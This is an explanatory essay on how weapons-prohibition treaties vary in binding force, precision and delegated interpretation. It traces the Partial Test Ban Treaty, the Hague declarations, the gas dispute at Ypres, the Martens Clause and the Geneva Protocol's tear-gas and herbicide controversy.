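# How prohibition treaties differ in binding force, precision and delegated interpretation, and what this shows about proposed treaties on autonomous weapons and frontier AI

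## What do binding force, precision and delegated interpretation mean?

A prohibition treaty is a written agreement in which states promise one another not to do something, such as use poison gas or test nuclear weapons in the open air. Governments have negotiated bans on weapons since the nineteenth century, and diplomats and campaigners now propose new treaties for weapons that pick their own targets and for the most capable AI systems. Two prohibition treaties can look alike but work very differently. One may impose a duty that a state can hardly escape, while another may let it leave on three months' notice. A treaty may describe the forbidden act exactly, or use a phrase that lawyers could reasonably read in opposite ways. If states disagree about the wording, a court may settle the dispute, or it may go unsettled.

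*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a widely cited article, distinguishes three features of international commitments. Obligation, or binding force, is how far a commitment legally binds a state. Precision is how exactly the text describes what a state must, may or may not do. Delegation is the authority that states give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Legalization is the combined level of all three.

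### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the basic rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. An agreement is binding if the states meant to create legal duties, and its title is little guide to whether they did. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an official glossary, lists the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong as a binding declaration and the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment as a non-binding one. Where the states' intent is unclear, Abbott and colleagues note, lawyers presume that a significant agreement is binding.

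The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which restricts nuclear tests, in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Signing did not yet make them parties, meaning states that have formally accepted a treaty and owe the duties in it. A signatory does have a smaller duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

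Ratification, the formal act of consent, comes after signature. The gap gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. For the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* (1963), the US Senate advised ratification on 24 September and the President ratified on 7 October, according to the edition published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. The United States deposited its ratification in the capitals of the three original parties on 10 October, and the treaty entered into force that day. This treaty needed ratification by all three original parties. Others need a fixed number of ratifications, or ratification by certain kinds of state. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede afterwards.

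From then on each party must perform the treaty in good faith, a principle called *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. It must also read the treaty in good faith, giving the terms their ordinary meaning in light of their context and the treaty's purpose, and taking account of what the parties have since agreed and done. The Vienna Convention sets out these rules of interpretation but has no general provision on whose reading prevails when two parties differ.

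A state can limit its duties when it joins a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of some provision for that state. It may do so unless the treaty forbids the reservation, the treaty allows only certain other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation also changes what other parties owe the reserving state. Suppose a treaty bans a weapon outright and state A, on joining, reserves the right to use it against anyone who uses it first. If state B accepts the reservation, B gains the same freedom against A, while B and C still owe each other the full ban. Silence normally counts as acceptance after twelve months. Parties to the same treaty can therefore have slightly different duties to one another.

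A state can also leave. Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause that sets out how. Without one, a state may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one party can entitle others to suspend the treaty, though they may not suspend the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removed an essential basis of the state's consent, and it radically transforms the state's remaining obligations. If a weapon merely became more useful than the negotiators expected, that would presumably not qualify.

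### Custom and soft law

A treaty creates no duties for states outside it without their consent. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that states have followed over a long period and accept as binding, so it needs no signature. A treaty rule may become custom and then bind states that never joined the treaty. A state that quits a treaty keeps any duty that it also owes under custom.

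Guzman and Meyer (2010) note in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not reached consensus about the concept of soft law. In the narrow sense, the term covers instruments with no legal force, such as recommendations, guidelines and most declarations. Abbott and colleagues use it more widely, for any arrangement that is weak in binding force, precision or delegated interpretation, including a fully binding treaty with vague wording or no third party to interpret it. The wider sense suits prohibitions better, because a weapons treaty can be fully binding and still be vaguely worded.

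A non-binding text can also work against a state that dislikes it. Declarations can shape what states do and what they expect of each other, and that practice can become customary international law or lead to a firmer agreement. This happened with some provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948.

### The three features, step by step

A legal obligation differs from a political promise mostly in what other states can do about a breach. If the commitment is legal, an injured state can claim reparation and, within limits, take countermeasures. Governments also have to argue about the text, its purpose and its exceptions, and an appeal to interest alone is no longer an acceptable answer. Abbott and colleagues dropped the older idea that law requires a sovereign who can enforce it, because virtually no international institution would meet that standard.

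Their scale of binding force starts with unconditional duties in plainly legal language, such as the rule that a diplomatic mission's archives are "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". Next come "political treaties", which everyone expects states to drop if circumstances change, and then duties with reservations, conditions or escape clauses. Under the UN climate convention, for instance, states act only after considering their national priorities. Lower still are duties merely to try, like the promise in the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, followed by recommendations from bodies with no power to make law. At the bottom are texts whose drafters expressly denied them legal effect, such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe. The states that agreed to it specified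 that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty.

Traffic laws show how precision varies. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, which settles in advance what is unacceptable. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, which leaves somebody, usually a court, to decide afterward on the facts. A standard lets the judge allow for unusual cases but gives less warning of what is forbidden. Commitments range from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation, through those that leave broad discretion, to standards that mean something only in a particular situation. The least precise are worded so loosely that nobody can tell whether a state complies. One vague commitment that matters for arms control is Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the parties undertake to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms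 race.

A precise rule can be lenient. "The Concept of Legalization" illustrates this in a footnote about drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. That instruction would slow them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Careful drafting can also create precisely defined loopholes. The paper still predicts that general wording will usually leave states room for self-serving interpretations.

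Delegation needs two scales, because a third party may settle disputes or make and carry out rules. For disputes, the low end is pure political bargaining. Next come mediation and conciliation, then non-binding arbitration, then binding arbitration, as in the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. Courts are at the top, and the strongest kind has general jurisdiction, takes cases directly from private people and can supplement the rules it applies. The scale for rule-making starts with a forum for negotiations and rises through recommendations, monitoring and technical standards to binding regulations with central enforcement.

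*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) divides delegation more finely into eight kinds of authority, among them adjudication, regulation, monitoring and enforcement, and research and advice. It also counts a meeting of all the parties as a body that can hold delegated authority. Under the Landmines Convention, for example, such a meeting can vote by majority to send a fact-finding mission to a member state, which must grant it access, with some limits. Abbott and colleagues wrote of authority granted to "third parties", a phrase that does not fit a meeting of the parties themselves well. Many weapons treaties have such meetings and no court, so anyone who scores these treaties has to decide whether the meetings count as delegation.

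### Eight combinations

If each feature is rated either high or low, there are eight possible combinations. Abbott and colleagues list them roughly from hardest to softest, giving most weight to binding force, then to delegation, and least to precision.

| Binding force | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property; International Criminal Court |
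| High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances |
| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, the 1992 UN programme on sustainable development |
| High | Low | Low | 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank; UN specialized agencies |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
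| Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven; spheres of influence |

Delegation is at most "moderate" in the non-binding rows because states almost never set up a court to apply rules that are not law. They delegate administration in those cases instead.

"The Concept of Legalization" says its ranking should not be treated as strict, and the middle rows are debatable. The 1985 ozone convention might well count as more legalized than Agenda 21, which is one row above it, because a real legal duty can outweigh a detailed text that binds nobody. The ranking also gives each feature only two values, which is too few to capture a case like the Helsinki accord, described as "moderately precise" in the body of the article but listed as "High". All three features are matters of degree, and the article concedes that none can be fully converted into a measurement, so two careful people could score the same treaty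 differently.

### Scoring the Partial Test Ban Treaty

The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1963) is short enough to score clause by clause, using the Centre for International Law's copy.

The treaty's binding force is high. Each party "undertakes to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" the forbidden explosions, and the treaty requires ratification and registration with the United Nations. Article IV softens this by letting a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardized its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues call the clause "self-judging" because only the withdrawing state decides whether such events have happened. They report that most arms control agreements repeat the clause word for word, and that its drafters originally meant it as a constraint, since states might otherwise have claimed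 an unconditional right to leave.

The treaty is mostly precise. It bans nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", so a state cannot escape the ban by describing a blast as engineering work. The ban covers the atmosphere, outer space and under water, including territorial waters and the high seas. An explosion anywhere else, which in practice means underground, breaks the treaty only if it causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that set it off. This last rule is slightly less precise, because the treaty does not specify how much debris counts or how to detect it.

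The Partial Test Ban Treaty delegates almost no authority. It provides for no court, inspectorate or agency, and has no clause on disputes. The three original parties keep the ratifications, pass on notices and convene a conference on amendments if a third of the parties ask for one. This role is administrative, except that each of the three can veto any amendment. Suppose that debris from an underground test drifts over a border, and the testing state says the trace is too slight to matter. The neighbouring state can protest or withdraw from the treaty, but the treaty provides no body to settle the dispute.

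The treaty is therefore binding and quite precise, and it delegates almost nothing. Abbott and colleagues also classify it this way, in the same row as the US–Soviet arms control treaties. These ratings don't measure how much the treaty forbids. A nuclear power could go on testing underground as long as the debris stayed within its own territory, even though the preamble called for an end to all tests. A conference declaration against every nuclear test would have been far stricter but rated far lower. Abbott and colleagues separate a rule's strictness from its legalization because of cases like this.

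### Who fills in a vague word

The ranking places a vague binding text with a strong court above a precise binding text without one. Abbott and colleagues regard many arrangements of the first kind as virtually equal to full hard law. Their model is the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, which prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to work out what that means. The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, took a similar approach. Its drafters wrote a rule where they could name the bad conduct in advance, such as agreements between firms to fix prices. They could not foresee every form of misconduct, so they added a standard against agreements that distort competition. Over the years, European judges and officials developed these loose articles into a detailed and precise body of law.

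The same wording can restrain a government less when there is no court to interpret it. In most areas of international relations courts are few and states seldom use them, so the governments that a vague norm should restrain are usually the ones that interpret it. No world legislature can overrule a self-serving reading. A government that says it is pursuing disarmament talks in good faith may be wrong, but Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains hardly anything that would prove it. "The Concept of Legalization" therefore treats precision as an especially important sign of legalization between states, where it has to limit the self-serving readings that judges would limit in domestic law.

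Bradley and Kelley point out that precision, though it adds to legalization, can reduce delegation, because an exact mandate leaves the court or agency less to decide. They attribute the UN Security Council's great power partly to the breadth of its trigger. The Council acts when it finds a "threat to the peace", and it decides what counts as one. At the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" to avoid a broad grant of authority. The relation is only a tendency, since Bradley and Kelley class that same court as a case of high delegation despite its fairly precise mandate, partly because of its subject matter.

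Abbott and colleagues can rate a treaty high on both precision and delegated interpretation, since a court can have wide powers to apply exact rules. But the two ratings cannot simply be added together, because a tighter definition leaves less discretion to whoever interprets it. A court would lose some of its authority, while states that interpret the treaty themselves would have less room to excuse their own conduct.

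### Why states choose softer forms

Guzman (2003), a legal scholar, lists the ways states can make their promises more credible: a formal treaty instead of soft law, compulsory dispute settlement, and monitoring. Each makes a state lose more if it breaks the agreement. States often leave these out, even though a state that wants others to keep their word ought to want all of them.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise the legalization scheme, give several reasons in separate work why states choose soft agreements. The simplest is that soft agreements are easier to reach, because governments bargain harder over words that a court will one day apply to them. A state that delegates also gives up some control over matters it may regard as vital. Where states cannot foresee how a problem will develop, a loose or non-binding arrangement lets them learn before they commit themselves.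 Soft agreements also help states with different interests and unequal power to compromise, since each can accept a text that none would accept in a harder form. On this view, vagueness in a treaty is usually deliberate.

The drawbacks of soft law depend on whether the parties tighten it later. The ozone agreements are an encouraging example. In 1985 states began with a binding convention whose language was general and in places only urged action, and two years later they added the precise Montreal Protocol. They later developed a procedure for handling non-compliance, which is weaker than a court but which Abbott and colleagues believe had some effect on behaviour. In other fields, the law did not harden. The whaling agreements stayed at about the same level for decades, and the move from fixed to floating exchange rates reduced legalization. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, in their *Introduction*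 to the journal issue in which the scheme appeared, describe similar unevenness in security, where arms control agreements had become more precise and elaborate but domestic opposition was holding up major ones. They do not treat harder law as better or inevitable.

Abbott and colleagues also deliberately left compliance out of their definition. In their sense, delegation covers the authority given to a court or agency, not whether states obey it. If they had made obedience part of hard law, hard law would be effective by definition, and researchers could not test whether a precise, court-backed ban restrains states better than a loose one.

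## What did the Hague prohibitions of 1899 and 1907 bind states to?

Some of the oldest weapons bans still in force come from two peace conferences at The Hague. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the first, in 1899, and 26 countries sent delegations. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, traces the invitation partly to moral concern and partly to money, since Russia was struggling to afford the quick-firing guns that Germany and Austria-Hungary had recently acquired.

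The delegates agreed on three short declarations against explosives launched from balloons, projectiles that spread poisonous gas, and bullets that expand in the body. Despite their name, the declarations are treaties, which states signed and ratified. The delegates also adopted a convention on land warfare with detailed rules attached, known as the Hague Regulations, which a second conference revised in 1907.

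### When the duty applied

The parties to the gas declaration "agree to abstain" from using the forbidden projectiles, which is a firm promise. But according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) text of *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the promise applies only in a war between two or more parties, and it stops binding them once a state outside the declaration joins either side. The balloon and bullet declarations contain the same clause.

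The clause presumably exists because no government wanted to give up a weapon that one of its enemies was free to use. But it goes further than that concern requires. Suppose A and B are parties and at war, and C, a small state that never signed, joins B's side. A may now use gas against B as well as C, and B may use it against A, even if C has no gas. Something like this happened in 1917, when the United States, which had refused to join the gas declaration, entered the First World War. On a literal reading, its entry released every belligerent from the declaration, if nothing had released them earlier.

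The revised convention on land warfare was even more fragile. Under Article 2 of the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), the rules apply only "if all the belligerents are parties". Serbia had signed the convention but not ratified it, so strictly speaking it did not apply in the First World War. The 1899 version stayed in force for states that had not ratified the new one, but lawyers were left to argue over what bound two enemies that had both ratified it. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried German leaders after the Second World War, found that all civilized nations had recognized the regulations as custom by 1939. The regulations therefore bound states whether or not they had ratified the convention.

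The declarations applied only to wars between parties, so they also excluded most colonial fighting. Britain had used expanding bullets on India's north-west frontier and in Sudan, and its delegate, Sir John Ardagh, caused consternation at the conference by defending their use against "savage races". But the ban he opposed would not have covered those campaigns, because Britain's opponents in them were not parties.

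The balloon declaration also had an expiry date. The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1)* limits the ban to five years. It also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase broad enough to include the aeroplane, which did not yet exist. The ban had lapsed by the second conference, and states then renewed it until "the close of the Third Peace Conference", as UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) records. The third conference never met, so the ban never reached its end date, and the Swedish legal database lagen.nu still lists the 1907 declaration as in force.

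The 1907 declaration has had very little effect. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign it. Britain and the United States ratified it in 1909, but when Britain went to war with Germany in 1914, it had no obligations to Germany under the declaration because Germany was not a party.

A party could leave any of the declarations, or the 1907 convention, by writing to the Dutch government, without giving a reason. Its withdrawal took effect after a year and applied only to itself. This notice period was four times as long as the one in the Partial Test Ban Treaty. A government that wanted to use gas in a war already under way could not free itself quickly by withdrawing, though it could be freed immediately if a non-party joined the war.

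Some states also limited what they accepted. Germany, Japan, Russia and others signed the 1907 convention with reservations about Article 44, which forbids an occupying army from forcing inhabitants to give information about the other side's forces. Turkey made a reservation about Article 3, which makes a state that violates the regulations liable to pay compensation.

### Narrow wording and broad wording

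*Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* is the most exact of these texts. It covers bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard casing leaves part of the core bare or has cuts in it. Anyone can check a bullet for those features. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, wanted to ban any bullet that caused needlessly cruel wounds, but the conference kept the wording about bullets that expand.

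Critics at the time thought the rule targeted the wrong feature of bullets. The surgeon Sir Alexander Ogston argued that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage, so all modern rifle bullets were cruel. Another medical writer, W. F. Stevenson, pointed out in 1914 that Germany's new pointed bullet, which had a reputation as humane, tended to tumble inside the body, causing terrible wounds.

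The ban on expanding bullets has still lasted. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets*, knew of alleged violations but no proven ones. This is partly because states gave up little by obeying. Few armies besides Britain's used such bullets in 1899, and Britain had dropped its plans to use them in combat by the time it joined in 1907.

The gas declaration forbids only projectiles "the sole object of which" is to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases. A shell that spreads gas and also throws out steel fragments arguably has two objects, and German lawyers later argued that such shells were lawful. Lawyers also disagreed about whether "deleterious" covered gases that irritate but do not kill.

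The Hague Regulations have much broader wording. Article 22 provides that the right to choose means of injuring the enemy "is not unlimited". Article 23 lists specific bans, including those on "poison or poisoned weapons" (Article 23(a)) and on arms, projectiles or material "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering" (Article 23(e)).

Article 23(e) draws on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. The declaration's preamble states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough, and that a weapon which uselessly adds to their suffering goes too far. To apply this test, someone has to compare a weapon's injuries with its military value, and the army that wants the weapon is likely to rate that value highly. The English translation of 1899 referred to arms "of a nature to cause superfluous injury",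 but the 1907 version used the word "calculated", which could suggest that the user must intend the suffering. The authentic French text did not change.

The standard in Article 23(e) does have one large advantage over the declarations, because it applies to weapons that nobody in 1907 had thought of.

### A court that could not act alone

None of these texts gave anyone authority to decide what its words meant. The Dutch government only kept the ratifications and passed on notices. The 1907 convention made a violator liable to pay compensation "if the case demands", but it set up no body to hear claims.

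In a separate treaty, the 1899 conference created the Permanent Court of Arbitration at The Hague, which despite its name was a permanent office and a list of arbitrators nominated by governments. Two states could choose a panel from the list to settle a dispute, and the panel's award bound them. The treaty recommended arbitration for disagreements about how to interpret treaties. Several of the diplomats who signed the 1907 convention were on the list.

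But a panel could hear a case only if both sides agreed to submit it. France could not force Germany into arbitration during a war, and the ICRC could not ask a panel whether gas was lawful. An award would have bound only the states in the dispute. On the scale of delegation that Abbott and colleagues use, binding arbitration ranks near the top, but the Hague weapons rules rank near the bottom because they did not oblige states to accept it.

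### Chlorine at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a front of about six kilometres, and the wind carried the gas towards the Allied trenches. Germany, France and Britain were all parties to the gas declaration. Chlorine was plainly an asphyxiating gas, and the cylinders' only purpose was to spread it. But the cylinders stayed in the German trenches, so the declaration did not cover them if a "projectile" is something thrown or shot.

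According to Hansard (1915), the record of British parliamentary debates, a member named Mr Denman asked within a month whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gas "except when emitted from a projectile". Harold Tennant, answering for the government, conceded that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but said the ban was obviously aimed at the spreading of gas "rather than the means" of spreading it.

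The German side has the stronger argument on the wording. Tennant's reading better explains why states wanted the ban, but an appeal to purpose can hardly justify ignoring a term altogether, and the whole sentence stating the ban depends on the noun "projectiles". The drafters' intentions are little help, since no one in 1899 foresaw how armies would use gas.

The argument therefore moved to the broader rules. The legal historian Vec (2017) traces it through the war and the 1920s in *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*. German writers maintained that gas was not "poison" under Article 23(a). Older commentaries gave them some support, since most connected the article with poisoned wells, food and weapons. But in 1905 the French professor Frantz Despagnet had compared gas in the air to poison in water.

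Antoine Pillet, a law professor at the Sorbonne, also thought that Article 23(a) covered only liquids and solids, because states had regulated gas elsewhere. If he was right, neither text covered a gas cloud released without projectiles, because the declaration applied only to projectiles. But under the opening words of Article 23, its list applies "in addition to the prohibitions provided by special Conventions", so a separate rule on gas shells should not have taken gas out of the general rule on poison.

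On Article 23(e), the Germans replied that gas caused no unnecessary suffering. Fritz Haber, the chemist who planned Germany's gas warfare, argued that some gases killed far less painfully than others. T. J. Lawrence, a British authority on the laws of war, thought that chlorine violated both parts of Article 23 but would have judged some other gases less harshly. Some German writers argued that the main purpose of gas shells was to render the enemy harmless and that spreading gas was therefore not their "sole" object. But nearly every weapon has that purpose, so on this reading the declaration would have banned nothing.

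The remaining defence was reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that answers an enemy's earlier breach. The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915) reproduced a French War Ministry document from February 1915 about grenades and cartridges that gave off irritating vapours, and accused the French of hypocrisy. French troops had used tear gas from August 1914. Germany had fired irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle that October, according to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Gas Warfare*. The French document also described the vapours as "not deadly", at least in small quantities, which makes a cloud of chlorine look like a disproportionate answer. Vec adds that a state pleading reprisal accepts that the rule was valid and that its own act would otherwise have broken it.

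When the ICRC appealed to all the warring powers in February 1918 to give up gas, the Allied governments called their own use of it a reprisal.

Each government had judged for itself whether its conduct was lawful. Haber told a parliamentary inquiry in 1923 that Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German General Staff, had apparently reviewed the legality of gas weapons himself and had no doubt that his orders were lawful. After the war, almost all opinion in Germany held that the gas attacks had been lawful, while Allied lawyers disagreed among themselves. No tribunal ever ruled on whether the cylinders broke the declaration. States eventually adopted new wording in the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, whose ban applies whether or not projectiles are used.

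### The Martens Clause

In the preamble to the 1907 convention, which repeats a passage from 1899, the parties acknowledged that they could not agree on rules for every situation, but said they did not mean to leave unforeseen cases "to the arbitrary judgment of military commanders". In cases that the Hague Regulations omit, civilians and fighters remain protected by principles of international law that result from established usage, "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers call this the Martens Clause, after Friedrich Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it.

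The Martens Clause began as a compromise after delegates in 1899 could not agree on when civilians who fight an invading army count as lawful combatants. The preamble singles out the two articles on that question, but the clause's wording is general. Applied to Ypres, it means at least that a German lawyer could not have shown that the attack was lawful just by showing that a cylinder was not a projectile and chlorine was not poison.

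Some soldiers rejected the whole approach. A German General Staff handbook of 1902 allowed a state at war to use any means that helped achieve the war's aim, within limits set by military custom rather than international law.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the clause adds. On the modest reading, it only preserves custom, so a weapon that no treaty mentions may still be unlawful if a customary rule forbids it. The United Kingdom took this position in the 1990s, when the International Court of Justice was considering the legality of nuclear weapons. It accepted that the lack of a specific ban did not make a weapon lawful, but argued that the clause prohibited nothing by itself. Russia argued that the clause no longer applied, because it was meant to last only "until a more complete code of the laws of war" appeared and later treaties had supplied one. On the broadest reading, humanity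 and public conscience are themselves legal tests. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen came close to this view in his dissent in the nuclear weapons case, and in 1948 an American military tribunal trying directors of the Krupp armaments firm had called the clause much more than a pious declaration.

The International Court's 1996 opinion affirmed that the clause still applied but did not settle which reading was correct. The ambitious reading would close gaps like the one at Ypres, but it would also give great power to whoever decides what the public conscience requires. In 1915, the belligerents would have decided. No international court has yet held a weapon unlawful based on the clause alone.

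## Who decides what the Geneva treaties prohibit?

Within about ten years, states repaired the wording that had failed at Ypres, but they did not appoint anyone to interpret the new text. They also mostly avoided appointing an interpreter for later Geneva treaties on war, the most important of which are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977. The Conventions and the Protocol are much harder to escape than the Hague rules, but governments still settle most questions about their meaning themselves. The ICRC advises governments, which are free to disagree with it.

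### A wider ban on gas

The Gas Protocol of 1925 came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in Geneva. According to NTI, the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for war, France suggested a protocol against using it, and Poland proposed adding germ warfare. States remained free to make and store both kinds of weapon. The League's military advisers had concluded in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025).

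The ICRC's text of the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925) condemns the use in war of such gases and of "all analogous liquids materials or devices". This wording closes the gaps that German lawyers had found in the Hague declaration, because it does not mention projectiles or a weapon's "sole object". It also covers mustard gas, an oily liquid at ordinary temperatures. The word "analogous" extends the ban to substances that nobody had made in 1925, but what counts as analogous is open to dispute.

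The parties to the Geneva Protocol "agree to be bound as between themselves", so they remain bound to each other even if a non-party joins the war, which would have released them all under the Hague declarations. But Zanders reads the phrase as making the Protocol a contract, which stops applying once a party breaks it and does not protect non-parties, colonies or insurgents. On that reading, it did not cover Iraq's 1988 gas attacks on Kurdish villages in its own territory.

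Many governments spelled this out in reservations. A typical reservation ends the state's duty towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, break the Protocol. Suppose A has made this reservation and is at war with the allies B and C. If C uses gas, A may use gas against B, even though B has complied. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1717th Meeting* (1969) records an American delegate, James Leonard, saying that the reservations had made the Protocol "in effect, a no-first use, rather than a non-use agreement".

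Most parties that made reservations have since withdrawn them. Under the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use such weapons, and a right to retaliate contradicts that promise. In 2004 the UN General Assembly voted 179 to none, with five abstentions, for *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, which asked the remaining states to withdraw their reservations. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a page archived in April 2026, still lists 23 states with reservations, including China, India, Israel, Syria and the United States. The US reservation applies only to chemical weapons, according to a list of parties that ProCon reproduces.

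The Protocol had 146 parties in April 2025, and most governments and scholars think its ban has become customary law, which also binds states that are not parties. The Protocol has no withdrawal clause. Its binding force is therefore high, though for much of its history a state's duty to obey the ban depended on what its enemy did.

The Geneva Protocol delegates almost no authority, since the French government only keeps the ratifications and passes on notices. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the United Nations set up a mechanism, legally based on the Protocol, that lets the Secretary-General investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Its investigators can establish what happened, but they cannot give the parties a binding interpretation of the Protocol.

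### The dispute over tear gas and herbicides

The English text of the Protocol refers to "other" gases, which read literally covers every gas. The French text, which is equally authentic, uses *similaires* ("similar"), which could limit the ban to gases that resemble poison. According to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017), an article on police weapons, most states have held that the ban covers tear gas. Governments preparing a disarmament conference around 1930 tried and failed to agree on a common reading.

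The question became urgent in 1965, when American forces began using tear gas widely in Vietnam. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued that the gases used there could not count as combat gases because police forces around the world used them too.

This argument leaves out the dose. CS, the main tear gas used in Vietnam, can kill at concentrations far above those that drive people away, and American soldiers used it to clear tunnels and bunkers whose size they had to guess. Using the lowest estimate of a lethal dose, the legal scholar Wil Verwey calculated that one grenade in a ten-cubic-metre shelter would produce that dose in under two minutes. Alje Vennema, a doctor working in Vietnam, treated between twenty and thirty people exposed to high concentrations and saw half of them die. American forces also used an older agent, DM, under instructions not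 to use it where deaths were unacceptable.

American aircraft also sprayed herbicides to remove the enemy's cover and destroy crops. Leonard argued that the Protocol did not ban chemical herbicides because they were unknown in 1925. Taken alone, this is a weak argument, because the word "analogous" would add little if it covered only what already existed. Britain argued more convincingly that there was very little evidence of any accepted rule against chemicals that harm plants.

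In December 1969, Sweden and twenty other states asked the General Assembly to settle the matter. Their resolution, *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (UN General Assembly, 1969), declared it contrary to international law to use chemicals in international conflicts for their "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". The Assembly adopted it by 80 votes to 3 (Australia, Portugal and the United States), with 36 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record.

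Much of the debate was about who had the right to interpret the Protocol. Leonard objected that the definition came from scientific experts, who had not claimed that it described the law. He also argued that the Assembly should not interpret treaties by majority vote. Britain and Belgium said that the Protocol's parties should decide what it meant. Japan added that the parties had not tried to agree on a reading since an earlier attempt failed around 1930. El Salvador's delegate proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, since the UN Charter gave the Assembly no power to interpret treaties.

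The legal objection was sound. A later agreement among the parties can settle what a treaty means, but only 51 of the Protocol's 98 parties had voted for the resolution. Thirty had abstained, and the rest had voted against, been absent or did not belong to the United Nations. These counts come from the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, a secret American study from 1971. The resolution was good evidence of what most governments thought, but it could not bind those that disagreed. The United States was also in an odd position, because it was defending its reading of a treaty it had signed but had not ratified.

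The secret study predicted that an opinion from the International Court would go against the United States, at least on tear gas. It also described how, because of the vague wording and the reservations, an enemy that regarded American tear gas as a first use of chemical weapons could claim to be free to reply with something far deadlier. The American defence department thought that governments would decide whether to retaliate in this way on political grounds, and that tear gas would not lead them to do so.

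The Senate's foreign relations committee would not move the treaty forward while the government insisted on its narrow reading. President Gerald Ford broke the deadlock in 1975 without changing the legal position. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 279*, Kissinger told officials that Ford was ready to give up first use as national policy to get the Protocol ratified. *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) then renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases, and of tear gas, except to save lives in defensive situations such as rescuing aircrew or controlling rioting prisoners. The United States ratified the Protocol two days later. A later president can change the renunciation because it is only a policy.

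The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and forbade using riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020) explains that the US Senate nevertheless made keeping Ford's order a condition of joining. Governments now mostly agree that firing tear gas at enemy troops in battle is illegal. The narrower question of whether using it to rescue a pilot is a "method of warfare", a phrase the convention does not define, remains open.

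### The four Conventions of 1949

The Geneva Conventions protect wounded soldiers on land, wounded and shipwrecked forces at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. They have 196 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

The Geneva Conventions bind states about as strongly as a treaty can. The parties owe one another these duties even in a war that also involves a non-party, whereas the Hague texts did not apply in such a war. States must respect the Conventions "in all circumstances" and may not take reprisals against the people the Conventions protect, so a government may not mistreat prisoners because its enemy did so first. A state may withdraw on a year's notice, but if it is at war, the withdrawal does not take effect until peace is made and the protected people are safely home.

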